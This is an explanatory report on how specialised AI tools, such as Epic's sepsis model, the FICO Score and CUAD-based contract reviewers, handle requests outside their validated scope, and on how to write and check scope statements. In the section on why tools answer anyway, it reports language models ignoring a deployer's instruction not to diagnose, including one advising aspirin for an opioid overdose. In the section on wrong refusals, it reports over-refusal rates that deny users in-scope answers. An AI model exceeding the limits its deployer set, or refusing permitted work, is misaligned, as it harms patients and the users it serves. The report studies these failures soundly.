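# How specialised AI tools should handle requests outside their validated scope

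## What a validated scope is and how requests fall outside it

A specialised AI tool is an AI system that a developer builds and offers for a narrow purpose, even if the underlying model can do much more. Hospitals use such tools to spot patients who are getting worse, lenders use them to estimate who will repay, and legal departments use them to check contracts. Each tool has been tested on particular tasks and particular people or documents. Users then give it work that the tests did not cover, often without noticing. What should happen then concerns the developer, the deployer (the hospital, bank or firm that puts the tool to work) and the user who acts on its output.

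### Three tools and what they are for

A contract-review tool, for example, might read a non-disclosure agreement and list the clauses that depart from a company's standard terms, with suggested rewording. Suppose its developer compared those lists with experienced lawyers' mark-ups of several hundred agreements, all in English and under English law. The developer would then have evidence of how the tool performs that task on agreements of that kind.

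The clinical example is a real model that Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, offers to hospitals. It estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which uses a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nursing assessments to give each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at four US health systems. All four had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results do not cover an untuned copy.

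The credit example is the FICO Score. According to FICO (2026), the company behind it, the score generally runs from 300 to 850 and predicts how likely a person is to repay a credit obligation as agreed. It draws only on the person's credit report and does not use income or employment. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that the company builds the score by looking at credit behaviour at two points 24 months apart. The evidence therefore concerns credit repayment by people who have a usable credit file.

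### Intended use and validated scope

A tool's intended use, or intended purpose, is what the developer says the tool is for, for whom and in what setting. Its validated scope is the set of tasks, inputs, people and settings for which there is evidence that the tool works, and this can be much narrower than the intended use.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, shows how a tool's intended use can extend beyond the evidence for it. Hospitals wanted the model to give early warning of sepsis. But Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested it, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic developed the model using the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, as the onset of sepsis. The developer's evidence was therefore about sepsis that clinicians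 had already recognised, and did not show that the model could warn them earlier.

A regulator's clearance does not necessarily mean that a tool has been tested for safety and efficacy. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices on the US market, 96 percent of which came through a route that rests on "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. Kim, who wants the system replaced, says this route was designed to remove requirements for safety and efficacy testing. Some developers will still have tested their devices thoroughly, but buyers have to ask for the results.

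An out-of-scope request is a question, case or document that falls outside the validated scope. Some are obvious, like a request for a recipe. A near-miss request closely resembles an in-scope one and is much easier to let through. For example, the first three pages of a consultancy agreement may read exactly like a non-disclosure agreement. An out-of-scope answer isn't necessarily wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a diagnosis from a language model that a clinical research platform offers for questions about configuration and documentation. The reply may be technically correct and still breach regulatory limits or professional norms. Without tests, nobody knows how often such replies are right.

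### Four ways of leaving the scope

The task can change while the input stays the same. A lawyer might give the contract reviewer an ordinary agreement but ask whether a court would enforce a clause. The tests showed only that the tool finds departures from standard terms. The same problem has arisen with stroke software. Some hospitals use programs that search brain scans for a blockage in a large artery and alert staff to suspicious scans, so that a physician reads those sooner. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter from the US device regulator, reminded health care providers that these programs only prioritise scans. An unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and the agency warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

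In credit, the same thing happens when a landlord uses a credit score to choose tenants. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *Comments on tenant screening request for information by FTC and CFPB* that the scores predict late loan payments but that there is no evidence they predict rent payments. People who pay their loans may well also pay their rent, but there is little data to test this. The *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, cites industry estimates that the consumer reporting system holds rental payment history for only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of renters.

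A request can also fall outside the scope because the people or inputs differ from those the tool was validated on. Someone gives the contract reviewer a lease, or a non-disclosure agreement in German. A hospital runs the stroke software on arteries the manufacturer never tested it on. Device regulators have long called this "off-label use". *Off-label use of a medical device*, from the UK's medicines and devices agency (MHRA), lists running a laboratory test on the wrong sample type as an example. Inputs can also be missing. Epic recommends discarding its current model's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that 30 percent of the encounters with sepsis fell within this exclusion.

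The FICO Score explicitly limits its inputs to credit files with at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. FICO estimates that about 2.5 million consumers have credit histories too new to score and about 16.2 million have files that are too out of date.

A change of user or setting is harder to see, because the request may look the same. Suppose lawyers checked every suggestion when the developer tested the contract reviewer, but a sales manager now accepts them all unread. Or suppose a credit card issuer adopts the version of the FICO Score that FICO tailored to car loans. In hospitals, the department matters a great deal. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within one institution and found that 95.1 percent of the clinical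 variables examined were statistically linked to sepsis in the emergency department, against 37.7 percent in intensive care. Fixed-rule scores performed worse where the variables they use were less strongly linked to sepsis, although machine-learning models held up better. A hospital that checked a fixed-rule score only in the emergency department would know little about how well it works in intensive care.

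Finally, conditions can change after a tool is validated. If the law on confidentiality clauses changes, the contract reviewer will keep approving the old wording. FICO releases new versions of its score every few years to keep up with consumer trends, so a lender on an old version relies on the habits of earlier borrowers. With the sepsis model, the alerts can cause the change. Clinicians who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics sooner, and researchers then test the model against a definition of sepsis that includes those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in their own data, but they watched for less than six months and hid the scores from clinicians, so the scores could not have affected what clinicians ordered.

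### Cases that are in scope but hard

A tool can also do badly on cases that its tests covered. Risk models are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Dutta and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours.

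The model performs worse in intensive care, but intensive care at that hospital group is still within the validated scope, because the researchers tested the model there and know how much worse it performs. The hospital can tell staff about the difference or set a different alert level. For an out-of-scope case, the hospital has no such measurement to act on. The score may not reveal the problem either, since it can be just as high or low, and look just as certain, as a score for a routine patient.

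### Why the tools answer anyway

The first Epic model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of scoring model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds everything up, and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Any set of numbers will give a result between 0 and 1, and no step in the calculation compares the patient with those in the training data. For example, if a model has one input, a constant of −3 and a weight of 0.5, an input of 4 gives z = −1 and a risk of about 27 percent. If someone types 40 by mistake, z becomes 17 and the risk is above 99.9999 percent.

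Epic's current model instead uses decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no splits until each patient reaches a final group with a value attached. Even patients with missing results get a value, so a refusal has to come from a separate rule or a separate measure of how unfamiliar the input is (an out-of-distribution score). Similarly, when FICO built a benchmark score without its usual minimum requirements for comparison, it produced numbers even for very thin and very old credit files.

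Language models are open-ended because they continue whatever text they receive. Their training data are also diverse and nonspecific, as Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) point out in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*. A model adapted to a single medical task still has general abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this clashes with how EU device law expects providers to manage risk.

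Often the main barrier to a tool acting outside its scope is a written instruction. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested such an instruction on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers told both models to act as a support tool in a doctor's office and to give no specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in emergencies. They then presented each of five emergencies five times. GPT-4 broke the instruction in every response and Llama 3 in 52 percent of its responses. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this seems inconsistent with their own list of the advice, which includes Llama 3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose.

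### The Epic sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) is the best-known external test of a specialised clinical tool, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the first Epic model. Wong, Otles and colleagues reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by public surveillance criteria and by diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7 percent.

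Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations and still missed 67 percent of sepsis cases (1,709). About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have mattered most.

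Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic's development and validation data covered 405,000 encounters. Even a sample that large could not make up for using the wrong definition of sepsis.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital looked at timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time over the whole stay. That fell to 62 percent with only the data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent with only the data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up the clinicians' suspicions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level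 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUCs that varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it performs better than the first. Across 227,091 encounters, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. There is now decent evidence that the model can give early warning at hospitals that tune it first.

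Copying another hospital's settings would be a mistake, though, because the alert level that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. False alarms also remain common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues add that the AUC at their hospitals ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which official definition of sepsis they used. With the definition they had used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when clinicians suspect sepsis.

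Neither study measured whether patients did better. Sepsis warnings can help. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a warning in the health record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The trial took place at one hospital, and the message may explain much of the reduction. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version.

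### Missed requests and wrong refusals

A missed request is an out-of-scope request that the tool answers as if it were in scope. A wrong refusal is an in-scope request that the tool declines, giving no output. Making a tool more cautious usually reduces missed requests but increases wrong refusals.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models accept off-topic questions and how often they refuse in-scope ones. It gave the models 21 narrow roles and tested them with in-scope questions and general exam questions unrelated to the role. In English, Llama-3.3 (70B) accepted 99.6 percent of the in-scope questions but refused only 70 percent of the off-topic ones. Mistral (24B) refused 99.9 percent of the off-topic questions but accepted only 73 percent of the in-scope ones. If 100 of 1,000 requests were off-topic, Llama would miss about 30 of them and wrongly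 refuse 3 or 4 in-scope requests, while Mistral would miss practically none but wrongly refuse about 240. Qwen-3 (235B) kept both errors below 1 percent, so a better model can ease the trade-off, at least when the off-topic questions are this easy to recognise.

The number of errors of each kind also depends on where the developer sets the boundary of the scope. The people whom the FICO Score leaves out include about 7.4 million whom the company calls "credit retired". They stopped borrowing years ago, mostly have excellent repayment records, and have a median age of 73. In an article that contrasts its rule with competitors' looser ones, FICO says scores from such old data are less reliable. A lender who thinks the old records are good enough would count 7.4 million wrong refusals, while FICO would count a score for any of these people as a missed request.

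## Writing the scope down so that it can be checked

The developer has to define the scope in writing before anyone can count missed requests or wrong refusals. The wording has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given request is in scope. "Supports contract review" is too vague, because readers could disagree about whether it covers a lease.

### The parts of a scope statement

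A usable scope statement covers eight things:

- the task: what the tool produces, and from what kind of request
- the inputs: format, language, length and any data that must be present
- the population: the kinds of people or documents in the developer's tests
- the user: who acts on the output, and what training they need
- the setting: where the tool runs and at what point in the work
- the evidence: which tests support all this, on which version of the tool, and with what results
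- the known limits: cases that are in scope but where the tool does worse
- the excluded uses: things that users are likely to try and that the tests did not cover

The last item is there for near-miss requests, even though anything the statement leaves out is already out of scope. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) recommends that developers name related uses that people might confuse with the intended one. One of its sample entries rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another limits an image classifier to black-and-white pictures and points users with colour pictures to a different model.

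Both entries are easy to check, because software can count tokens and detect colour. To make the rest of a scope statement checkable, the developer picks something observable, sets a value for it, and decides who or what will check it. For a sepsis model, "adult inpatients" becomes an age of 18 or over and an open admission. The setting becomes a list of the departments where the hospital has tested the model. Epic's advice on early scores becomes a rule that the tool shows no score if the visit began less than an hour ago and the record holds no blood count.

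A computer can already check a credit file against FICO's minimum requirements, such as the age of an account. But the file looks the same whether a lender or a landlord ordered the score. To check the purpose, the seller has to ask customers why they want the score, compare their answers with a list of permitted purposes, and rely on them to tell the truth.

Other conditions need a person to check them. Software can confirm that someone has logged in as a lawyer, but not that the lawyer has read the contract. For these conditions, the statement should name who checks and what record they leave, such as a signature on each set of suggestions. If nobody can think of a way to check a condition, the developer should rewrite it. "Routine agreements", for instance, might become a list of contract types and a maximum length.

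### A contract reviewer tested on CUAD

CUAD (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a public dataset for training and testing contract-review software. It contains 510 contracts in English, with more than 13,000 marked passages. The contracts come from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, and belong to 25 types of commercial agreement, such as distribution, licensing, franchise and supply. Law students supervised by experienced lawyers marked the passages, using 41 categories. Some categories are basic facts, like the parties and the governing law. Others are clauses that a company would want to know about before signing, such as exclusivity, caps on liability and restrictions on competing.

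Suppose a developer trains a tool on 408 of these contracts and tests it on the 102 in CUAD's standard test set. Its scope statement might look like this:

| Part | Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Highlight passages that belong to any of CUAD's 41 categories | Users pick categories from a fixed list |
| Inputs | A complete contract in English, as readable text | Software detects the language, looks for missing page numbers and rejects unreadable scans |
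| Population | 24 named types of commercial contract, under the law of a US state | The user picks the type; software compares it with the title and reads the governing-law clause |
| User | A lawyer, or a colleague whose work a lawyer reviews | Login role |
| Setting | First reading of a contract, before a lawyer's own review | A named lawyer signs off before anyone can export the results |
| Evidence | Results for each category on 102 test contracts, with the date and version of the tool | The buyer compares the version on sale with the version in the test report |
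| Known limits | Categories with few test examples or a high miss rate | Software marks these categories on screen |
| Excluded uses | Judging whether a clause is enforceable or fair; employment contracts, leases and non-disclosure agreements; treating "no clause found" as proof that there is none | Software compares the request and the contract type with this list; the lawyer confirms missing clauses by reading |

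This statement is narrower than a sales team might expect. CUAD's categories do not include confidentiality or indemnity clauses, which are common in commercial contracts. The dataset has only three contracts of the type that covers non-compete and non-solicitation agreements, so the statement excludes that type. CUAD contains some contracts under foreign law, but too few to show how well the tool handles any one country's contracts. Companies file only their more important contracts on EDGAR, and these tend to be more complicated and more heavily negotiated than everyday ones.

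This evidence has weaknesses. CUAD has been public since 2021, so a language model may have been trained on its marked-up contracts, and a careful developer would add a test on unpublished ones. An overall score can also hide weak categories. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored close to 100 percent in some categories and only about 20 percent in others. Today's models are much stronger, but a buyer should still ask for the results by category.

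Now suppose that users upload four documents.

The first is a distribution agreement under New York law, and the user wants to see any exclusivity and assignment clauses. Distribution agreements are one of the named types, and both clause categories are on the list. If the file is complete and the user is a lawyer, the request meets every condition and is in scope.

The second is an employment contract from a company in Munich, written in English and under German law. The user selects "non-compete". The file passes the input checks because it is complete, readable and in English, but it fails on both contract type and governing law. Without those two checks, the tool would probably highlight the right paragraph, and the employer might conclude that it is protected. Under German law, however, a clause that stops employees from competing after they leave generally does not bind them unless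 the employer promises to pay compensation, and CUAD has no category for that promise. Having two separate checks helps because the contract would still fail on governing law if the user mislabelled it as a consulting agreement.

The third is a supply agreement under Delaware law, and the user asks whether a court would enforce its exclusivity clause. The document passes every check, but the task is outside the tool's scope. CUAD's markings record where a clause is and contain no information about how courts treat it. A tool that offers only a menu of categories avoids this problem because users can't type the question, but adding a chat box would let them.

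The fourth is a software licence under California law, and the user asks for the cap on liability and the indemnity. Only the cap is one of the 41 categories, so half the request is in scope. Most lawyers would expect the two to go together and would have no reason to suspect that the tests covered only one. The software therefore needs to apply the conditions to each clause a user asks for, as well as to the document.

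### Wording that implies a medical purpose

In medicine, the wording of a scope statement also helps determine whether the law treats the product as a medical device. Under UK rules, this depends on whether the manufacturer intends the product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a disease, as shown by its labelling, instructions and promotional material. The MHRA discussed this issue with developers, clinicians, academics and patient representatives at a workshop on 5 February 2026, as part of AI Airlock, its programme for examining regulatory problems using real AI products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy and cover only products built on language models.

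Delegates thought that certain words in an intended-purpose statement tend to imply a medical purpose, including verbs such as "diagnose", "assess", "screen", "estimate" and "reduce", and nouns such as "disorder" and "syndrome". Outputs that tell users about a change of dose or treatment, or that predict a risk linked to a condition, also tend to imply one. But the delegates did not think single words were enough to decide whether a purpose is medical, because the intended user and the person who makes the decision also matter. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, for example, but delegates felt it could be medical advice when a tool gives it to patients on obesity medication.

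They also distinguished between replies by their phrasing. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is unreliable because a language model may hedge in one reply and not in the next, and a worried patient may not notice the difference. It is also hard to reconcile with the same document's summary of existing rules, under which an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

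Numan, a digital healthcare provider, was one of two companies that brought real boundary cases. It currently offers its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool, but plans to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Delegates felt that Nu would approach the boundary once it began to interpret an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found the current rules unclear on whether telling users they are anaemic, or have low iron, is a direct diagnosis. Numan could at least use software to check the part of the boundary that concerns interpreting medical data, by controlling whether test results reach the model.

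TORTUS makes a tool that listens to consultations, transcribes them, and drafts clinical notes and letters. It is registered in the lowest-risk class of medical device on the company's own declaration. It is hard to say when picking out the clinically relevant parts of a conversation becomes decision support, which would probably move the product into a different class. The written scope could require every statement in a note to correspond to something said in the room. A reviewer could check this against the transcript and catch a diagnosis that the tool had added. This check would not catch an omitted allergy, so the developer would need a separate test for omissions.

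Delegates did not think disclaimers were enough for either kind of product. They said that whether a product is a medical device should depend on what it does and the risks it poses, not on a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice". They wanted to prevent off-label use with technical limits, such as restricting replies to predefined uses or switching off diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools. They acknowledged that users who run into these limits may go to a general-purpose chatbot that has none.

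The delegates also advised manufacturers against using names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. For products close to the boundary, they suggested publishing a "Disqualification Statement" to explain why the product is not a medical device. The MHRA would not enforce such statements, so their value would depend on companies keeping them honest and up to date.

### From model cards to HTI-5

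A buyer can check a scope statement only if the developer shares it. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that developers would publish with each model, listing its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Their sample card for a smile detector lists finding smiling photos as a suggested use and detecting emotions as out of scope. Readers can see from the card how this exclusion follows from the evidence, since the people who labelled the pictures judged only whether a face was smiling, not what the person felt.

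Model cards were voluntary, but in January 2024 the US government made similar documentation compulsory for part of the health market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software, and 96 percent of US hospitals had a certified system in 2021. Under its HTI-1 rule, a certified system that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to selected users in plain language.

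ONC's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists all 31. Four describe the tool's intended use, intended patients, intended users and role in the decision, for example whether it informs clinical management or replaces it. Two more, under the heading "cautioned out-of-scope use", deal with the tool's limits. One covers tasks, situations or populations in which users should be wary of applying the tool, and the other covers known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations. The rest cover matters such as funding, training data, validation, fairness, monitoring and updates. The full list is a good template for a scope statement, even outside medicine.

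The rule was weaker on evidence. Developers could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all those about external validation (tests on data from a source other than the developer's own). A hospital could therefore receive a full description of a tool's purpose but no outside evidence that it worked. The rule also did not require software to act on the out-of-scope entries, so a tool that carried a caution against use on children could still give a child a score.

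ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" Soon afterwards, at the start of 2025, hospitals began to receive systems with these attributes. A year later, after a change of administration, ONC proposed to abolish them.

ASTP/ONC (2025), as the agency then called itself, gave several reasons in the proposal. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at an attribute, or that the requirement had improved care. When it introduced the rule, it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, and it now believed such benefits were not appearing. Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. They also complained that the rule burdened them while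 other technology companies selling similar tools did not have to follow it. The agency also cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI.

In its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, called the removal premature because the requirement had been in use for less than a year and developers had already paid to build what it required. The association argued that the attributes were mainly for the teams that evaluate AI tools for a whole health system, and only secondarily for clinicians at the bedside. It also asked how the agency had searched for evidence before concluding that there was none.

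AMIA has the stronger argument about evidence. A year is a short time to publish research on hospital purchasing, and the claim about clinicians came from companies that bore the cost of the rule. But AMIA did not show that the attributes worked either. It stated that health systems ask for model cards when they consider a tool, without giving figures or an example of a card that exposed a bad tool.

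ONC went ahead and published the final rule, known as HTI-5, as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, the review of the rule by GAO, the federal audit office. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for record-software developers, welcomed several of the rule's changes.

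According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-AI blog, a large majority of those who commented on the attributes wanted to keep them. The essay summarises the final rule's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. It objects that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. It advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. Large hospitals can probably insist on this, but small ones may have little bargaining power with their record suppliers.

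### How scope statements fail

Many scope statements are too vague to test. Workshop delegates complained about "lifestyle" and "wellness", whose meaning changes with the patient. "For use by qualified professionals" is also vague because it does not name the qualification. A buyer can test the wording by giving two colleagues the same twenty requests, including some near misses, and asking them to decide separately whether each is in scope or out of scope. Wherever they disagree, the statement needs a clearer condition.

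Marketing can also contradict a sound scope statement. The CUAD-tested tool's documentation might exclude questions of enforceability while its website calls it "your AI lawyer" and shows a customer asking whether a clause will hold up in court. Users are more likely to have seen the website. The person responsible for the scope statement should therefore compare it with the product's name, advertisements, sales demonstrations and any sample questions on the opening screen. Registration can mislead customers too. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that companies might benefit commercially when customers mistake self-certification in the lowest-risk class for a mark of quality.

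Other statements are clear and consistent but go further than the evidence, as happened with the first Epic sepsis model. A respectable test can also look broader than it is. Suppose the contract reviewer makes no serious error on any of n test contracts, and that these are a random sample of the contracts it will meet. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of contracts with a serious error could still be as high as

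1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all 102 test contracts, this limit is 2.9 percent, which many buyers would accept. But the contracts cover 25 types, an average of about four per type, and for n = 4 the limit is 53 percent. So the developer has fairly good evidence about the mixture of contracts in CUAD and very little about, say, franchise agreements alone. A law firm that mainly handles franchise agreements should ask for a separate test on those before it relies on the tool.

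## Detecting unfamiliar cases in scoring and imaging models

A scope statement protects users only if something checks each case against it. When a tool takes a fixed set of numbers or an image, software can do much of this checking before the model runs. It should apply eligibility rules first, then look for bad or missing inputs, and finally test for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ statistically from the data the developer built the model on. A failed eligibility rule gives the user a reason to act on, such as "this patient is 15", whereas a statistical test gives only a number. Missing values can also distort the statistical tests, so the software should handle them first.

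### Eligibility rules

An eligibility rule compares a recorded fact about a case with a list or range from the scope statement. Under such a rule, a sepsis model for adults gives no score to a patient under 18, a lender's model for car loans gives no score for a credit card application, and a contract review tool whose scope excludes leases rejects them. Medical images usually come in DICOM format, whose header records the scanner's manufacturer and model, so software can compare these with the scanners in the developer's tests.

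The scanner's settings can matter too. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival from CT scans, separates familiar scans from unfamiliar ones by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current. In its experiments, these differences systematically shifted the model's confidence. A hospital that lowers the tube current to reduce radiation could therefore change the model's predictions without any change in its patients. The header normally records these settings as well, so a rule can cover them.

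Each rule also needs an instruction for blank entries. If the header does not name the scanner, the safe choice is to treat the check as failed and ask the user. Rules don't help when the record is wrong, for example because a clerk picked the wrong loan product, and they cover only the differences the developer thought of. They can also cause wrong refusals. If a software update changes a scanner's version name but not its images, the tool will reject every scan until the developer tests the new version and adds it to the list.

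### Input quality and missing values

A range check tests whether each number is a possible value. It can catch typing errors, such as entering 40 instead of 4 in the earlier logistic regression example. It is less useful for catching mistakes over units. Laboratories report blood glucose in either milligrams per decilitre or millimoles per litre, and a reading of 30 is possible in both, though dangerously low in the first and dangerously high in the second. The software therefore has to read the unit along with the number.

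Image tools sometimes receive the wrong kind of picture. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of eye clinic software that reads photographs of the retina but may receive a picture of the outside of the eye or even a chest X-ray. Medical images of one kind tend to look alike because staff take them with dedicated devices under standard conditions, so the study examines whether a filter for wrong images needs deep learning. For mistakes as obvious as a chest X-ray, a small filter that needs little computing power may well be enough, and a clinic can check this by testing it on pictures that staff have misfiled.

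When a value is missing, software often fills the gap with an average or an estimate so that the model can run. Later checks then can't distinguish the estimate from a real measurement unless the software records which values it filled in. The software should count the gaps before filling them, and give no score if an essential value is absent. FICO's minimum file requirements and Epic's advice on patients without a blood count are both rules of this kind.

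### Highest class probability and energy

Most statistical tests reduce each case to a single score and compare it with a cut-off, which the developer chooses according to the cost of each kind of error. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible class a raw output z, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

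Here K is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability of class k. The score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar case. Calculating it requires no extra training and almost no extra computation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it still performs about as well as more complicated scores on standard benchmarks.

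Using the highest class probability as a familiarity score catches cases in which several classes get similar probabilities, as may happen with a blurred scan, but it misses unfamiliar cases in which one class gets a high probability. In the earlier example, the typing error produced a risk above 99.9999 percent, so this score would rank that case among the most familiar the model had processed.

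The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a highest probability of 88 percent, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy score also takes account of their size:

E = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The energy is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second. Training tends to produce larger logits for familiar cases, so a higher energy (closer to zero or above it) suggests an unfamiliar one. The score can therefore detect a case in which all the logits are small but one is still clearly larger than the rest.

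The energy score misses unfamiliar cases that produce a large logit. A logistic regression is equivalent to a classifier with two logits, 0 and z. In the earlier example, the ordinary patient had z = −1 and therefore an energy of about −0.3, while the typing error had z = 17 and an energy of −17. The error would look much more familiar than the ordinary patient by this measure.

### Mahalanobis distance

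Measuring how unusual the inputs are, instead of relying on the model's output, makes that error easy to catch. If the inputs in the training data averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, then an input of 40 is 18 standard deviations from the average. With several inputs, developers often use the Mahalanobis distance. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explains that they tend to prefer it to the ordinary straight-line distance because it takes account of how the features vary together. Its square is

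d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of the case's features, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together.

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, the number of open accounts and the total credit limit. The developer standardises them so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People with more accounts usually have a higher total limit, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The formula then becomes

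d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

One applicant is at +2 on both features, with many accounts and a high total limit. The squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4. Another applicant is at +2 and −2, with many accounts but a very low total limit. The squared distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of applicants have a squared distance below 9.2, so the test flags only the second applicant.

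A range check would pass both applicants, because values of +2 and −2 are not unusual on their own. Straight-line distance would not separate them either, since both are 2.8 from the average. The second applicant may really have several small store cards, or the credit bureau may have mixed up two people's files. The test can't determine which, so a member of staff has to check.

The same example shows why missing values matter. Suppose the second applicant's credit limit is missing from the file:

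| Credit limit used in the test | Squared distance | Flagged at 9.2? |
|---|---|---|
| True value (−2) | 40 | Yes |
| Average of all applicants (0) | 11.1 | Yes |
| Best estimate from the number of accounts (+1.6) | 4.0 | No |

Filling in the missing limit with the best estimate hides the odd combination, because the estimate is calculated as if this applicant followed the usual pattern. Using the average instead would also flag an ordinary applicant who has many accounts and a missing limit.

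Credit features are often far from normally distributed, so the developer should take the cut-off from past applicants instead of using the theoretical 9.2. Adding features makes an odd pair harder to detect. With 500 features, the 99 percent cut-off rises to about 576. If the other 498 features are typical, they contribute about 498 to the squared distance, and the odd pair adds 40. The total of 538 is below the cut-off, so the applicant passes the test.

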